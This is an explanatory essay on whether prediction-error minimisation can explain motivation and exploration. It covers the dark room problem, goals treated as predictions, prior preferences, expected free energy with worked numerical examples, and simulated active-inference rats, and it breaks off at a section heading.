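# Whether prediction-error minimisation can ground motivation and exploration in agents

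## Prediction error, surprise and the dark room problem

Predictive processing is a family of theories in cognitive science and the philosophy of mind according to which the brain's central task is to minimise prediction error, the difference between what it predicts it will sense and what it senses. The brain keeps a running guess about the causes of its sensory input, predicts the signals those causes should produce, and uses any mismatch to correct the guess. Many supporters extend this account of perception to action, emotion and motivation, and some extend it to all living things. *Predictive coding I* (Sprevak, 2024) lists "predictive coding", "free energy minimisation" and "prediction error minimisation" among the names for this more ambitious version.

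Motivation and exploration are hard cases for the view that everything an agent does serves to reduce prediction error. On this view, drinking when thirsty must serve that aim, and so must walking round a corner to see what is there. The standard objection is that an agent with only this aim would do best to find a dark, silent room and stay in it. Whether the objection succeeds depends on what the agent minimises, and the literature uses several related quantities.

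### Surprise, precision and free energy

All of them start from a generative model, which is an agent's probabilistic model of how hidden states of the world and its own actions produce its observations. In the simplest case, it is a joint distribution p(s, o) over states s and observations o. This is the product of a prior p(s), the probability of each state before any observation, and a likelihood p(o | s), the probability of each observation in each state. Suppose someone's model gives a probability of 0.1 that the window in their room is open, and a probability of feeling a draught of 0.9 if it is open and 0.1 if it is shut. The overall probability of a draught under the model is then 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18.

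The surprise of an observation is its negative log probability under the model, −ln p(o). Here a draught has a surprise of 1.71, and still air, with probability 0.82, has a surprise of 0.20. An observation that the model treats as certain has a surprise of zero. This measure is different from the feeling of being surprised. In *The Problems with Prediction*, Sims borrows an example from the philosopher Andy Clark in which an audience gasps when a magician produces an elephant on stage, though such an event is not especially improbable in a magic show.

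Surprise can also be calculated only relative to a model. In *Free-energy minimization and the dark-room problem*, Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) imagine camera robots at a football ground that are all built to minimise surprise and all see a pink blob in the corner of their image. One robot's model covers only the statistics of the image, in which blobs are normal, so it does nothing. Another's model treats untextured patches as improbable, so it wanders the stadium until it finds a tartan flag. A third, whose model includes the rules of football and the habits of large animals, infers that a pink elephant is on the pitch and flees.

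Surprise connects to prediction error most simply when the model predicts a quantity, such as a temperature, with bell-shaped (Gaussian) uncertainty around a predicted value ô:

−ln p(o) = (o − ô)² / 2σ² + ½ ln(2πσ²)

The first term is the squared prediction error divided by twice the variance σ². The inverse of the variance is the precision, the confidence that determines how much an error counts. If an agent predicts 20 degrees and its thermometer reads 23, the error contributes 4.5 to surprise with a good thermometer (variance 1) and 0.5 with a poor one (variance 9). The second term grows with the variance, so an agent gains nothing by treating every signal as noise. Buckley, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *The free energy principle for action and perception*, derive a fuller version with two errors, one between the signal and its prediction and one between the agent's current estimate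 and its prior expectation, each weighted by its precision. A badly chosen precision makes an agent draw the wrong conclusion from its data. Sims gives the example of someone who estimates the long-term growth of tourism in Rio de Janeiro from a count taken during the Olympics.

Experience can remove some surprise but not all of it. For example, an agent might toss a fair coin, or a trick coin that has either two heads or two tails. If the agent doesn't know which the trick coin has, the expected surprise before the first toss is the same for both coins, ln 2 or about 0.69. One toss of the trick coin reveals the result of every later toss, so its uncertainty is reducible. The fair coin's uncertainty is irreducible, because past tosses don't help predict the next one. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (2026) defines information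 gain, the expected change in an agent's beliefs from making an observation, as the expected surprise minus the irreducible part. Information gain is therefore 0.69 for the first toss of the trick coin and zero for any toss of the fair coin.

An agent often cannot compute surprise directly, because p(o) is a sum over every hidden state that could have produced the observation, and the number of terms can grow exponentially. Free energy is a substitute that the agent can compute. Let q(s) stand for the agent's current beliefs about the hidden state. Then

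F = Σ q(s) ln [q(s) / p(s, o)] = −ln p(o) + D[q(s) ‖ p(s | o)]

The middle expression uses only the agent's beliefs and its generative model, both of which the agent has. Writing p(s, o) as p(s | o) p(o) gives the right-hand expression. Its second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the agent's beliefs are from the exact posterior, the beliefs that Bayes' rule would give after the observation. This divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match. Free energy is therefore never lower than surprise, and equals it only when the agent's beliefs match the exact posterior under its own model.

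The draughty room shows what perception and action each contribute. The person feels a draught while still believing there is a one in ten chance that the window is open, although Bayes' rule now puts the chance at one in two. The free energy is 2.08. Updating the belief to one in two lowers it to 1.71, which is the surprise of a draught, and no other belief about the window can lower it further. Shutting the window replaces the draught with still air, and the surprise falls to 0.20. Buckley and colleagues make the general point that perception only tightens the bound, and that an organism has to act and change its sensory input to lower surprise itself.

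### A loss, a reward and a principle

Researchers put prediction error to three different uses, and the dark room objection does not bear on all of them.

The most familiar is as a loss, a number that training reduces in order to fit a model to whatever data arrive. A weather service that fits a forecasting model to forty years of records uses error in this way. The average surprise of data from a source splits into two parts:

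average surprise = entropy of the data + divergence of the model from the data

The entropy measures how unpredictable the data are in themselves. Since the data do not change, training can reduce only the divergence, and the loss cannot fall below the entropy.

Prediction error can also serve as a reward or penalty that steers action. The agent's choices then affect which data it receives, so the entropy of the data is no longer a fixed lower bound on its prediction error. An agent penalised for surprise can reduce the penalty by understanding its surroundings or by moving to more predictable ones. Engineers have built agents that are rewarded for surprise, agents that are penalised for it, and agents that switch between the two. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* notes that one surprise-minimising design is meant for unstable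 environments and is open to the dark-room failure in stable ones.

The third use is as a general principle about living systems. The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle starts from the observation that organisms persist only by staying within a narrow range of states. A surviving fish is typically in water, so being out of water is an improbable state for a fish, and fish survive by avoiding such states. In a textbook quoted in Godfrey-Smith's *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction* (2025), Friston and two co-authors claim that "all facets of behavior and cognition in living organisms follow a unique imperative", namely to minimise the surprise of their observations. In the 2012 dialogue, however, Friston calls the principle a characterisation of systems that exist, not a mechanism, and likens it to the principle of least action in physics, which does not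 by itself give any planet's path. Someone could accept such a principle without knowing what happens inside an animal when it gets up to drink.

The dark room is a problem for an agent only if its prediction error influences which data it gets. Sims observes that a theory of perception alone avoids the problem because it doesn't cover where the perceiver goes. An animal that learns its model of the world from prediction error but chooses its actions to get food also avoids it, because it has no reason to prefer the room, however predictable the room is. The free energy principle faces the problem because Friston adds that action, too, should minimise free energy. *Generative models as parsimonious descriptions of sensorimotor loops* (2019) links the paradox to the same move from perception to action, in which researchers took models designed to represent the world accurately and applied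 them to creatures that need to act.

### The dark room problem

The idea behind the dark room objection is older than the objection. Klein (2018), in *What do predictive coders want?*, finds it in a 1992 paper by the mathematician David Mumford, who wrote that the cortex strives for perfect prediction of the world, a kind of nirvana in which new stimuli barely register. Mumford meant this as an observation about the brain, not as a problem for any theory.

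The dark room problem got its name in 2012, in a paper that Friston and colleagues wrote as a conversation between an information theorist (Thornton), a physicist (Friston) and a philosopher (Clark). Thornton argues that if agents have no substantive model and simply register how often different data occur, they would reduce surprise by shutting out their senses or seeking the least stimulating place available. If they may have any model at all, the problem disappears, but the hypothesis starts to look true by definition. Friston answers that an organism minimises its average surprise given its model, H(s | m), where s stands for the sensory signals and m for the model. The critics have in mind the entropy of the signals alone, H(s), which is low in a dark room. A creature whose model predicts a rich and changing world will find the room surprising and leave, though some animals have models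 that suit the dark and do live in caves.

This answers the simple version of the objection. A dull room makes the entropy small but leaves a large divergence between the data and the model, so the total can still be high. But this answer depends on the model staying the same. An agent that learns will come to predict darkness and silence, and the divergence will then shrink too. The critics then asked why that should not happen.

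A common first reply is that bodily needs would drive the agent out of the room. In the blog post *Is prediction error minimization all there is to the mind?*, Jakob Hohwy argues that the theory concerns average, long-run error, which rises after a while in the room because we don't expect to be hungry, thirsty or lonely. Sun and Firestone (2020), in *The Dark Room Problem*, think this leaves the problem unsolved, because hunger in a dark room is highly predictable. They quote Klein's summary of what the occupant would have to forecast: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die". Everyone agrees that a hungry person would leave, but the question is why prediction error would make them do so.

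In its strongest form, the problem concerns an agent whose only aim is to minimise prediction error, and which can choose where it goes and revise its predictions. In the dark room, light and sound do not vary, and the agent soon learns how its hunger will rise. Its aim gives it no reason to leave. Looking further ahead does not obviously help, since an agent that can forecast its hunger for an hour can also forecast it for a week. Sun and Firestone accept that exploring might sharpen an agent's predictions and so reduce error later, but they doubt that this explains dancing, riding rollercoasters, giving to charity or reading poetry.

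They also identify a gap in the explanation. An agent can remove a mismatch between a prediction and the world by changing either one. A thirsty agent that predicts it is drinking can find some water, or it can stop predicting that it is drinking, which may well be easier. In the example of the draughty room, shutting the window reduces surprise to 0.20. If the person instead revises the model so that the window is open nine days in ten, a draught has a probability of 0.82 and its surprise is also 0.20, but the person is still cold.

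Godfrey-Smith has since restated the problem in Darwinian terms. A male funnel-web spider spends nearly all his life in a den, ambushing passing prey. To mate, he must go out into much less certain conditions, since no female will come to him. Staying in the den keeps surprise low, but a spider who always stayed would leave no offspring. Hunger can't explain why he goes, because in his den he is well fed and in no bodily trouble. In a second case, corals release their gametes into the sea in response to environmental cues, and the release succeeds if other corals of the species spawn at the same time. A coral gets no sensory feedback on whether its timing was good, so better timing doesn't make the signals it receives afterwards more predictable.

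Lundh (2026), in a review of the textbook *Active Inference*, argues that an earlier, shorter version of Godfrey-Smith's argument misses its target because surprise is always relative to a model and human models include a preference for light. Friston gave the same answer in 2012. It applies to the spider only if the spider's model contains something like an expectation of mating, which it may. But that expectation would then explain the spider's behaviour, and a critic can fairly ask how it got there and why a long, uneventful stay in the den does not erode it. The coral is a harder case still, because the reply depends on an outcome that the animal can sense.

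### What it would take to ground motivation

To ground motivation in prediction error is to explain it by the minimisation of error, not just redescribe it in those terms. This is difficult because the theory starts with so little. Klein (2020), in *Predictive Processing*, says it has "no desires, no drives, no reward signals". A successful account has to meet three demands.

A theory that grounds motivation in prediction-error minimisation must explain why agents have the goals they have. For example, a male funnel-web spider leaves his burrow to find a mate, and a thirsty person wants water but not contaminated water. One proposal is that goals are themselves predictions, which the agent acts to fulfil. The theory must then explain where those predictions come from and how they change when the agent learns that something is no longer worth having. Otherwise, a theorist could account for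 any behaviour by positing a suitable prediction, which is why critics call the theory trivial.

A theory that uses only predictions must also explain why an agent's goals move it to act. *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* (Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, 2024) sets out the traditional view, which philosophers trace to David Hume, that beliefs alone never motivate and action also needs a desire. On this view, a belief that doesn't match the world should change to fit it, whereas an unmet desire calls for a change in the world. A theory without separate desires therefore needs another explanation of why some mismatches lead the agent to act and others lead it to change its mind. *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* (2025) also argues that an agent could keep its free energy low in perception, learning, planning and the choice of actions and still fail to fulfil its preferences.

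Finally, the account must explain why an agent explores even when it needs nothing. Exploration usually raises prediction error at first, so the account must show what the agent gains from it. Some theorists answer that minimising prediction error includes reducing future uncertainty. They must also specify which uncertainties the agent should try to reduce. Someone curious about the two coins would toss the trick coin once and lose interest, and would not keep tossing the fair coin, even though its results would continue to surprise them.

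## The view that goals are predictions an agent acts to fulfil

Friston, Clark, Hohwy and the psychologist Sander Van de Cruys answer the dark room objection by treating goals as predictions. On their view, a thirsty person predicts that they are drinking, senses that they are not, and removes the error by getting a drink, without needing a separate desire for water. Clark states the claim most generally in *Beyond desire?* (2019), where he argues that desires are webs of prior beliefs and that a single construct plays the roles of both belief and desire.

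### Why the dark room would be surprising

In 2012, Friston replied that surprise depends on the model. A year later, he restated this in terms of what agents expect of themselves. In a passage that Sun and Firestone quote, he writes that darkness is surprising "because we do not expect to occupy dark rooms".

In *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems*, Bruineberg, Rietveld and colleagues (2018) explain what such an expectation might contain. The distribution of human body temperature peaks at around 37 degrees, so readings of 29 or 41 are very surprising and also signs of danger. Sometimes an animal has to act before such signs appear. A mouse, for example, has to hide before a hawk sees it, so it needs a model of how hiding now will affect what it senses later.

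Sun and Firestone objected that hunger in a dark room is predictable, so it need not produce any error. Clark (2015), in *The Dark Side of the Predictive Mind*, considers the similar case of a famine, in which people know that they will go hungry. He suggests that their brains may still contain a deeper prediction of being fed, perhaps only implicit in the simple mechanisms that regulate the body. If so, someone in a dark room could forecast their hunger correctly and still have a large error relative to this deeper prediction, and the error would grow with the hunger. Hohwy's claim that long-run error rises in the room would then hold even for someone who predicted their hunger perfectly.

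Clark doubts, however, that these deeper predictions are really predictions. They seem to him more like structural features of the body, such as the skin's capacity to heal, and he prefers to treat them as a background against which genuine prediction takes place. This is a large concession to the critics, because if the need for food is part of the background, minimising prediction error may explain how a hungry person finds food but not why they look for it.

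### Where the expectations come from

Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020), in *Controlled Optimism*, a reply to Sun and Firestone, trace these expectations to several sources. Some are innate. The body has set points, such as adequate blood glucose, which low-level mechanisms continue to expect throughout a famine. Others come from habit, because repeating an action makes the prediction that one will do it again more precise. People also adopt expectations about themselves from their parents and peers.

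Many of these expectations have to be optimistic, because a starving animal that fully expected to starve would have no error to correct. Van de Cruys and colleagues borrow the philosopher William James's idea that evidence for a belief sometimes becomes available only after someone adopts it. For example, a person who expects to be able to swim gets into the water and finds out whether they can. But someone who expects too much is soon disappointed and becomes less confident about the future.

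Van de Cruys and colleagues draw their evidence partly from research on placebos. People who confidently expect pain relief often experience some, with effects that reach the spinal cord, and the size of the effect varies when experimenters manipulate their confidence. This is good evidence that the precision of a prediction can affect the body, but it concerns pain relief, not why people start to act. They also note that clinical depression is associated with greater realism and reduced motivation. This fits their view, but it doesn't show whether people lose motivation because they lose optimism.

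An early simulation shows how a learned expectation can work as a goal. Junker and colleagues describe a 2009 model by Friston and others in which an agent first experienced the correct sequence of movements without being able to act. Once it could act, it made its observations match the sequence it had learned. The agent acquired its goal through ordinary learning, but only because the experimenters had chosen what it would experience.

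Van de Cruys and colleagues think that treating goals as predictions improves on everyday explanations of behaviour. Saying that people give to charity because they want to be charitable is nearly circular. Describing how they came to expect charitable behaviour of themselves would be more informative. But a theory that treats desires as separate from predictions could also describe how people learn to want things, so the argument supports studying how goals develop more than it supports reducing goals to predictions.

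### From a prediction to a movement

The account also has to explain how a prediction can move a limb. Clark's *Predictions, precision, and agentive attention* (2017) treats the desire for a glass of water as "a prediction that I am drinking a glass of water now". That prediction leads to more detailed ones about proprioception, the sense of the body's position and movement. The brain predicts the signals the muscles and joints would send during a reach for the glass.

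At this point the arm is still, so the actual signals don't match the predicted ones. Ordinarily, the brain would correct the prediction and register that the arm is at rest. To prevent this, it temporarily lowers the precision of the signals that indicate stillness, so the prediction of movement persists. Reflex circuits in the spinal cord then contract the muscles until the signals match the prediction, by which time the hand has reached the glass.

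Predictions about the inside of the body work in a similar way. If someone's temperature is lower than predicted, the error can trigger shivering. When shivering isn't enough, the brain can predict a larger action, such as putting on a coat, and the body moves to fulfil that prediction.

Precision determines how far the agent acts and how far it changes its mind. Suppose an agent expects a body temperature of 37 degrees and senses 34. If both the expectation and the sensor have Gaussian uncertainty, Bayes' rule gives a belief that is an average of the two, weighted by their precisions:

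belief = (π₁ × 37 + π₂ × 34) / (π₁ + π₂)

Here π₁ is the precision of the expectation and π₂ is the precision of the sensor. If these are 9 and 1, the belief settles at 36.7, which is 2.7 degrees above the sensed temperature, and the agent can remove this error only by warming up. If they are 1 and 9, the agent mostly revises its belief, which settles at 34.3 and leaves an error of 0.3 degrees.

These figures omit the weighting in the formula that Buckley and colleagues derive, which multiplies each error by its precision. The weighted sensory error is 1 × 2.7 for the first agent and 9 × 0.3 for the second, so a single reading gives both the same incentive to warm up. They begin to differ when each agent's belief becomes its expectation for the next reading. If the temperature is still 34, the second agent now expects 34.3 and is only 0.3 degrees short, whereas the first expects 36.7 and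 is 2.7 degrees short. A precise expectation therefore leads to action because it lasts long enough for the agent to act on it.

Bruineberg and colleagues describe the same trade-off over longer periods. An agent learns when it changes easily and its environment doesn't, but a rigid agent in an easily changed environment alters its surroundings until they match its expectations. Their example is the path people wear across a park by repeatedly cutting the same corner. In their simulations of foraging, the relative inertia of agent and environment determined the state the two settled into.

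### Whether the agent needs an accurate model

The first agent in the temperature example senses 34 degrees, but it acts because it keeps believing that its temperature is 36.7, which is probably false. Junker and colleagues point out that optimistic agents must in general misrepresent their environments by expecting them to be more favourable than they are. This seems strange in a theory that began as an account of how the brain represents the world accurately.

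In *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference*, Baltieri and Buckley (2019) investigate the problem with a simulated agent based on active inference, the theory that agents reduce free energy by acting as well as by revising their beliefs. They conclude that the paradox arises mainly from a long-standing but mistaken belief that agents should have accurate models of the world. They trace this belief to traditional computational theories of cognition.

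*An active inference implementation of phototaxis* (2017) describes a light-seeking agent that behaves adaptively even though its simple model bears little resemblance to its environment. The agent illustrates the view that a model exists to guide action. On that view, a light-seeking agent in a dark room has no reason to correct its expectation of light. The expectation is a target, like a thermostat setting, and isn't wrong just because the room is dark.

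This argument is convincing against the assumption that a predictive agent must come to expect darkness, but it doesn't show why an agent would expect light. An agent set to expect darkness would go straight to the dark room, and both agents would be minimising prediction error. The simulations therefore support the claim that predictions can serve as goals, but they don't explain where an agent's particular goals come from.

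### Why the agent doesn't just revise its prediction

An agent still revises a high-precision expectation, only more slowly. Suppose the first agent in the temperature example cannot get warm and takes nine independent readings of 34 degrees. Together these carry as much weight as its original expectation, so its belief falls to 35.5 degrees. With enough readings it would come to expect the cold and lose its reason to seek warmth. People stranded in the cold do not usually lose the urge to get warm.

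Some theorists propose that certain predictions cannot be revised, or are so precise that no realistic amount of error would change them. A thirsty person who cannot give up the prediction "I drink water when I'm thirsty" can remove the prediction error only by drinking.

Klein objects that people do give up such predictions. Sun and Firestone report his examples of someone who learns that the water is unsafe, someone observing a religious fast and someone on hunger strike. All are thirsty or hungry, but none drinks or eats as the supposedly unrevisable prediction requires. Junker and colleagues present the difficulty as a dilemma. The prediction must resist evidence to explain why a thirsty person acts, but must also respond to evidence to explain how that person learns that the water is no longer worth having.

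Ordinary Bayesian updating doesn't help, because the agent would also learn from the wrong evidence. A long period of thirst without water would count against the prediction that one drinks when thirsty, so the agent would lose the prediction when it most needed it. Building in exceptions, such as "unless the water is unsafe, or I'm fasting", doesn't help much either. The list would have to cover almost every situation the agent could meet, and with enough exceptions the prediction would simply describe what people do. Sun and Firestone add that nobody is born knowing about fasting rituals, so it isn't clear how that exception would get into an innate, unrevisable prediction.

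Van de Cruys and colleagues reply that no prediction needs to be permanently unrevisable, because precision shifts with context. In the hunger striker's case, social or ideological expectations temporarily have higher precision than expectations about the state of the body. The striker's model still predicts a full stomach, but another prediction, that she will refuse food, has more influence over what she does. This also explains why a hunger strike is hard, since the bodily prediction keeps producing errors and the striker still feels hungry.

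The reply also covers some cases in which people give up a goal. Van de Cruys and colleagues describe a child who sees herself as brilliant at maths and then discovers that she isn't. At first the expectation works as a goal, but after enough disappointment she revises it as she would any other belief. Whether she acts or revises the expectation depends on how confident she is that she can bring the expected state about. They add that the agent's model includes expectations about when to act and when to revise.

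This kind of confidence fits the maths example better than the contaminated water. The child learns that she probably cannot attain what she expected, whereas the thirsty person can drink contaminated water as easily as clean water but has a reason not to. Explaining the refusal requires a second expectation, such as staying healthy, that now has more precision than the expectation of drinking. This may be right, but it leaves unexplained why health takes priority.

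The same question arises about the hunger striker. Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024), in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, suggest that affect, meaning emotion and mood, helps to settle such priorities. They call the predictions that take priority in the brain's hierarchy "first priors", and argue that affect adjusts precision as the situation changes. A desire then makes certain opportunities for action stand out as inviting. A bakery, for example, would stand out to a hungry person walking through a town.

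Ransom, Fazelpour and Mole raised a related objection about attention, which the theory explains as adjusting the precision of error signals. They argued that this cannot account for people choosing to attend to something. Clark replied in a 2017 paper that they were wrong to trace voluntary attention to desires without analysing those desires. In his view the desires are predictions too, so nothing outside the system of predictions has to adjust precision.

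Precision measures confidence, which is different from importance. A hunger striker may doubt that she will last the week and still refuse today's meal. If her precision is high because the strike matters to her, then "precision" here means something that looks more like value. If it is high because she is confident that she will refuse, researchers need a way to measure that confidence separately from the refusal. Experimenters can do this in placebo studies, where they change people's confidence and then observe the effect. Van de Cruys and colleagues claim that their theory is testable in this way, because once researchers have specified an organism, its environment and its initial expectations, its behaviour should follow from the attempt to minimise long-term error. Nobody has yet specified these things for a hunger striker in enough detail to test the claim.

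### Prior preferences

Later versions of active inference avoid some of these difficulties by separating what an agent forecasts from what it aims at. A prior preference is a probability distribution over future observations. It represents what the agent expects to observe and therefore acts to bring about. Junker and colleagues quote Friston and co-authors, who in 2015 defined preferred outcomes as those an agent expects, before any evidence, to bring about through its behaviour. One of their examples is arriving at one's destination.

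Because of this separation, the agent treats past and future observations differently. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) describes perception as making the model consistent with past observations, and action as making future observations consistent with the model. The agent can therefore accept that it is cold now and still plan to be warm later. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) quotes a summary by Millidge and colleagues, in which the agent assumes it has achieved its goals and works out which actions it most probably took.

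To choose between plans, the agent gives each one a score called its expected free energy, and lower scores are better. The part of the score that concerns goals is the risk, which measures how far the outcomes the agent forecasts for a plan diverge from its preferences:

risk = Σ q(o | plan) ln [q(o | plan) / p*(o)]

Here q(o | plan) is the forecast probability of observation o under the plan, and p*(o) is its probability under the prior preferences. The rest of the score concerns what the agent would learn.

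Suppose an agent's prior preferences give a probability of 0.9 to being fed and 0.1 to being hungry. If it stays in the dark room, it will certainly be hungry, so the risk is ln (1 / 0.1), or about 2.30. If it goes out, it has a 0.8 chance of finding food, so the risk is 0.8 ln (0.8 / 0.9) + 0.2 ln (0.2 / 0.1), or about 0.04. Under the usual rule, the probability of choosing a plan is proportional to e raised to minus its score. If these are the only two plans and risk alone determines their scores, the agent goes out about 90% of the time.

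Prior preferences answer Sun and Firestone's point about predictable hunger better than the earlier appeal to bodily needs did. An agent with these preferences gives staying in the room a bad score because it accurately forecasts hunger there. Learning more about the room doesn't help, because this changes the forecast but not the preferences. Junker and colleagues imagine an agent that prefers to see red and discovers that everything around it is blue. It comes to expect blue but still prefers red, which is one reason they regard prior preferences as effectively desires.

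Prior preferences differ from an ordinary reward because the agent tries to match a distribution, so making a good outcome more likely isn't always better. In the example above, a plan that guaranteed food would have a risk of ln (1 / 0.9), or 0.11, which is slightly higher than the risk of the plan with an 80% chance. A modeller who wants the agent to prefer guaranteed food has to set the preferred probability of being fed closer to one.

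Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, tested how much such choices matter. Their simulated agents had to get from the top left to the bottom right of a three-by-three grid without knowing in advance how their moves would change their position. Of the 256 possible four-move plans, six led to the goal. Some agents had hard preferences, which put nearly all the probability on one square, and others had soft preferences, which spread it according to distance. One group of each type also had intermediate goals, with a different preferred square or set of squares at each step. Each of the four groups had ten agents, and each agent ran for 200 episodes.

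With hard preferences and intermediate goals, all ten agents reached the final square in every episode from the eighth onwards. Agents without intermediate goals learned more slowly. Their success rate dropped sharply around the fiftieth episode, then recovered, and at least 60% of them succeeded in most later episodes. But they eventually discovered all six routes, while the agents with intermediate goals learned less about how the grid worked. The experiment is small, but it shows that agents using the same method to reduce free energy can behave very differently depending on their initial preferences.

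The method did not produce those preferences. Torresan and colleagues note that researchers generally have to specify an agent's preferences in advance, because active inference agents cannot usually learn what they should do. In some models agents do learn their preferences, but Junker and colleagues find far less work on this than on how agents learn about their environments.

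## The view that reducing future uncertainty makes an agent curious

Prior preferences can explain why a hungry agent leaves the dark room, but not why a comfortable one would. Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, imagine adding an intravenous drip, a thermostat and anything else the body needs to the room, and they doubt that anyone would stay even then. Bodily expectations can't drive people out of this "Homeostatic Room", because the room fulfils all of them. The occupants might leave because they expect to see friends or go hiking, or just because they are curious about what is outside.

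Several supporters of predictive processing argue that curiosity follows from the aim of avoiding surprise. To avoid surprise over the long term, an agent has to know how its world works, and it can find out only by going where it can't yet predict what will happen. It therefore accepts more prediction error now to have less later.

### From variety to information

Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013), in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, separate two questions: why an agent that minimises surprise doesn't look for an empty room, and why it actively seeks new experiences. They answer the first as Friston did, by making surprise depend on the agent's model. For the second, they score each plan by its risk, the mismatch between forecast and preferred outcomes, with the sign reversed:

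−risk = H[q(o | plan)] + Σ q(o | plan) ln p*(o)

The first part is the entropy of the forecast outcomes, which is higher when the plan could lead to many different ones. The second part is the expected utility, the average log probability of those outcomes under the agent's preferences. The agent does best to pursue a single outcome if it strongly prefers that one, and to spread its visits among several if it likes them about equally. Schwartenbeck and colleagues suggest that this is why people care more about variety when they buy chocolate bars than when they buy cars.

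However, seeking variety is different from seeking to learn. Suppose an agent has no preference between heads and tails, so p* is 0.5 for each, and it can toss either a fair coin or the trick coin that has two heads or two tails. Before the first toss, both coins have a risk of zero. If the trick coin lands heads, the agent forecasts heads with certainty for its next toss, and that coin's risk rises to ln (1 / 0.5), or 0.69. The fair coin's risk stays at zero, so the agent will favour that coin from then on, although it can learn nothing from tossing it.

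In *Curious Inferences* (2020), Seth, Millidge and colleagues replied to Sun and Firestone's original paper. They argue that an agent's actions change what it will sense later, so an agent that must keep its error low over long sequences of actions has to reduce its uncertainty about the world. To minimise surprise in the future, it "needs to be a curious, sensation-seeking agent in the present". They make the argument precise with expected free energy, a score that rewards learning itself.

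### Expected free energy

Ordinary free energy scores an agent's beliefs against an observation it has already made. To score a plan, the agent has to average over observations it has not made yet:

G = Σ q(o, s | plan) ln [q(s | plan) / p*(o, s)]

G is the expected free energy of the plan, and lower is better. Here o is a future observation and s is the hidden state that would produce it. The agent's forecast of the state is q(s | plan). Multiplying this by the likelihood p(o | s) gives the joint forecast q(o, s | plan). The last term, p*(o, s), is the agent's generative model with its prior preferences built in.

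That last term equals p*(o) p(s | o), the preferred probability of the observation times the probability of the state given the observation. In place of p(s | o), modellers usually put q(s | o, plan), the belief the agent would hold after making the observation. The logarithm then separates into two sums:

G = −Σ q(o, s | plan) ln [q(s | o, plan) / q(s | plan)] − Σ q(o | plan) ln p*(o)

The first sum is the information gain, measured as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the agent's new belief from its old one. The second sum, with its minus sign, is the average surprise of those observations relative to the agent's preferences, or the expected cost. In short:

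expected free energy = expected cost − information gain

An agent with this score will follow a plan that leads to outcomes it prefers less if it would learn enough from it. *Scaling active inference* (2019) calls the preference term "extrinsic value" and the information term "intrinsic value". Seth and colleagues claim that the information term arises naturally from the mathematics, but critics dispute whether it follows from minimising error.

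The two coins show the difference from the 2013 score. Both have an expected cost of 0.69 on the first toss, because the agent gives heads and tails a probability of 0.5 each. The trick coin also offers an information gain of 0.69, so its expected free energy is zero, while the fair coin's is 0.69. Under the usual rule for choosing between plans, the agent has a two-in-three chance of tossing the trick coin first. After it has tossed the trick coin, both coins have an expected free energy of 0.69, and the agent no longer favours either.

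Modellers also write the same quantity as risk plus ambiguity. Ambiguity measures how unpredictable the observations would be even if the agent knew the hidden state. The two versions agree because information gain is the entropy of the forecast observations minus the ambiguity. On the first toss, neither coin has any risk, but the fair coin has an ambiguity of 0.69 and the trick coin has none. The 2013 score contained only the risk, so it was the same for both coins. *Sophisticated Inference* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2020) gives switching on a light in the dark as an everyday example of reducing ambiguity.

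### Learning the present state and learning how the world works

A person in a draughty room might want to know whether the window is open. This is a question about the present state, and the answer goes out of date when someone shuts the window. They might also want to know how often an open window causes a draught. This is a question about a parameter of their generative model, and the answer will be useful on other days too.

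*Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) describes an agent that has to learn two sets of parameters. One set, A, gives the probability of each observation in each state. The other, B, gives the probability of each next state given the current state and the agent's action. Friston and colleagues call information about states "salience" and information about parameters "novelty". If the agent is uncertain about A, its expected free energy includes a further term:

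−Σ q(o, s | plan) D[q(A | o, s) ‖ q(A)]

This term measures how far the agent's beliefs about A would move, on average, once it had seen which observation a state produces. It has a minus sign because the agent seeks to learn.

In the simulations, agents learn A by counting how often each observation has occurred in each state. If there are two possible observations, Friston and colleagues' formula implies that the expected gain from one more visit to a state is about 1 / (2N), where N is the total count so far. The gain is about 0.05 after ten visits and 0.005 after a hundred, so an agent loses interest in a state as it learns about it. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (Kandemir and Çelikok, 2026) shows that an agent can lose interest too soon to find the best action.

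### The simulated rat

*Sophisticated Inference* tests these ideas on a simulated rat. In the first maze, the rat started each trial in the centre. One of the two upper arms held a reward and the other a punishment, such as a foot shock. A cue in the lower arm correctly indicated the rewarded side 95% of the time. The rat knew the layout but not which side held the reward. It had 32 trials. Each allowed two moves, enough to read the cue and then enter an upper arm. After the first couple of trials, the reward was always on the left.

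A simulated rat that minimised expected free energy and planned two moves ahead read the cue and then collected the reward. From trial 16 it went straight to the left arm, because by then the cue gave it little new information. Friston and colleagues also simulated a rat that considered one move at a time and had no information term. It found the centre and the cue equally attractive, since neither brought reward or punishment. It read the cue only when it happened to go that way, and on some trials it entered neither upper arm. After enough trials, it learned to go left.

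This comparison is weaker evidence for a separate information term than it looks, because Friston and colleagues removed the term only from a rat that looked one move ahead. A rat that cared only about reward but planned two moves ahead could work out that reading the cue would raise its chance of a reward from 50% to about 95%, so it would read the cue without any curiosity.

In the second maze, an eight-by-eight grid, no later reward could explain the exploration. The rat knew where it was and how each move would change its location, but not which squares would give it a mild shock. It preferred safety to shocks and had no preferred location. Over 64 moves it visited nearly every square and tended to avoid those it had already explored. With the information term removed, the rat returned to its starting square after the first move and stayed there for the rest of the simulation, because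 it knew that square was safe and had no reason to go anywhere else.

The second rat had in effect found a dark room. Only the scoring differed between the two rats, so the information term must have caused the first one to explore. The modellers chose to include that term, and the result shows only how the formula behaves in a program, not that living rats use anything like it.

Friston and colleagues then gave the curious rat a preference for the centre of the grid. They placed it in the maze five times, for eight moves each. After four visits it had learned enough to plan the shortest safe route to the centre, and it had explored only the part of the grid around that route. Its preferences therefore affected both what it was curious about and where it ended up.

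### Curiosity about a rule

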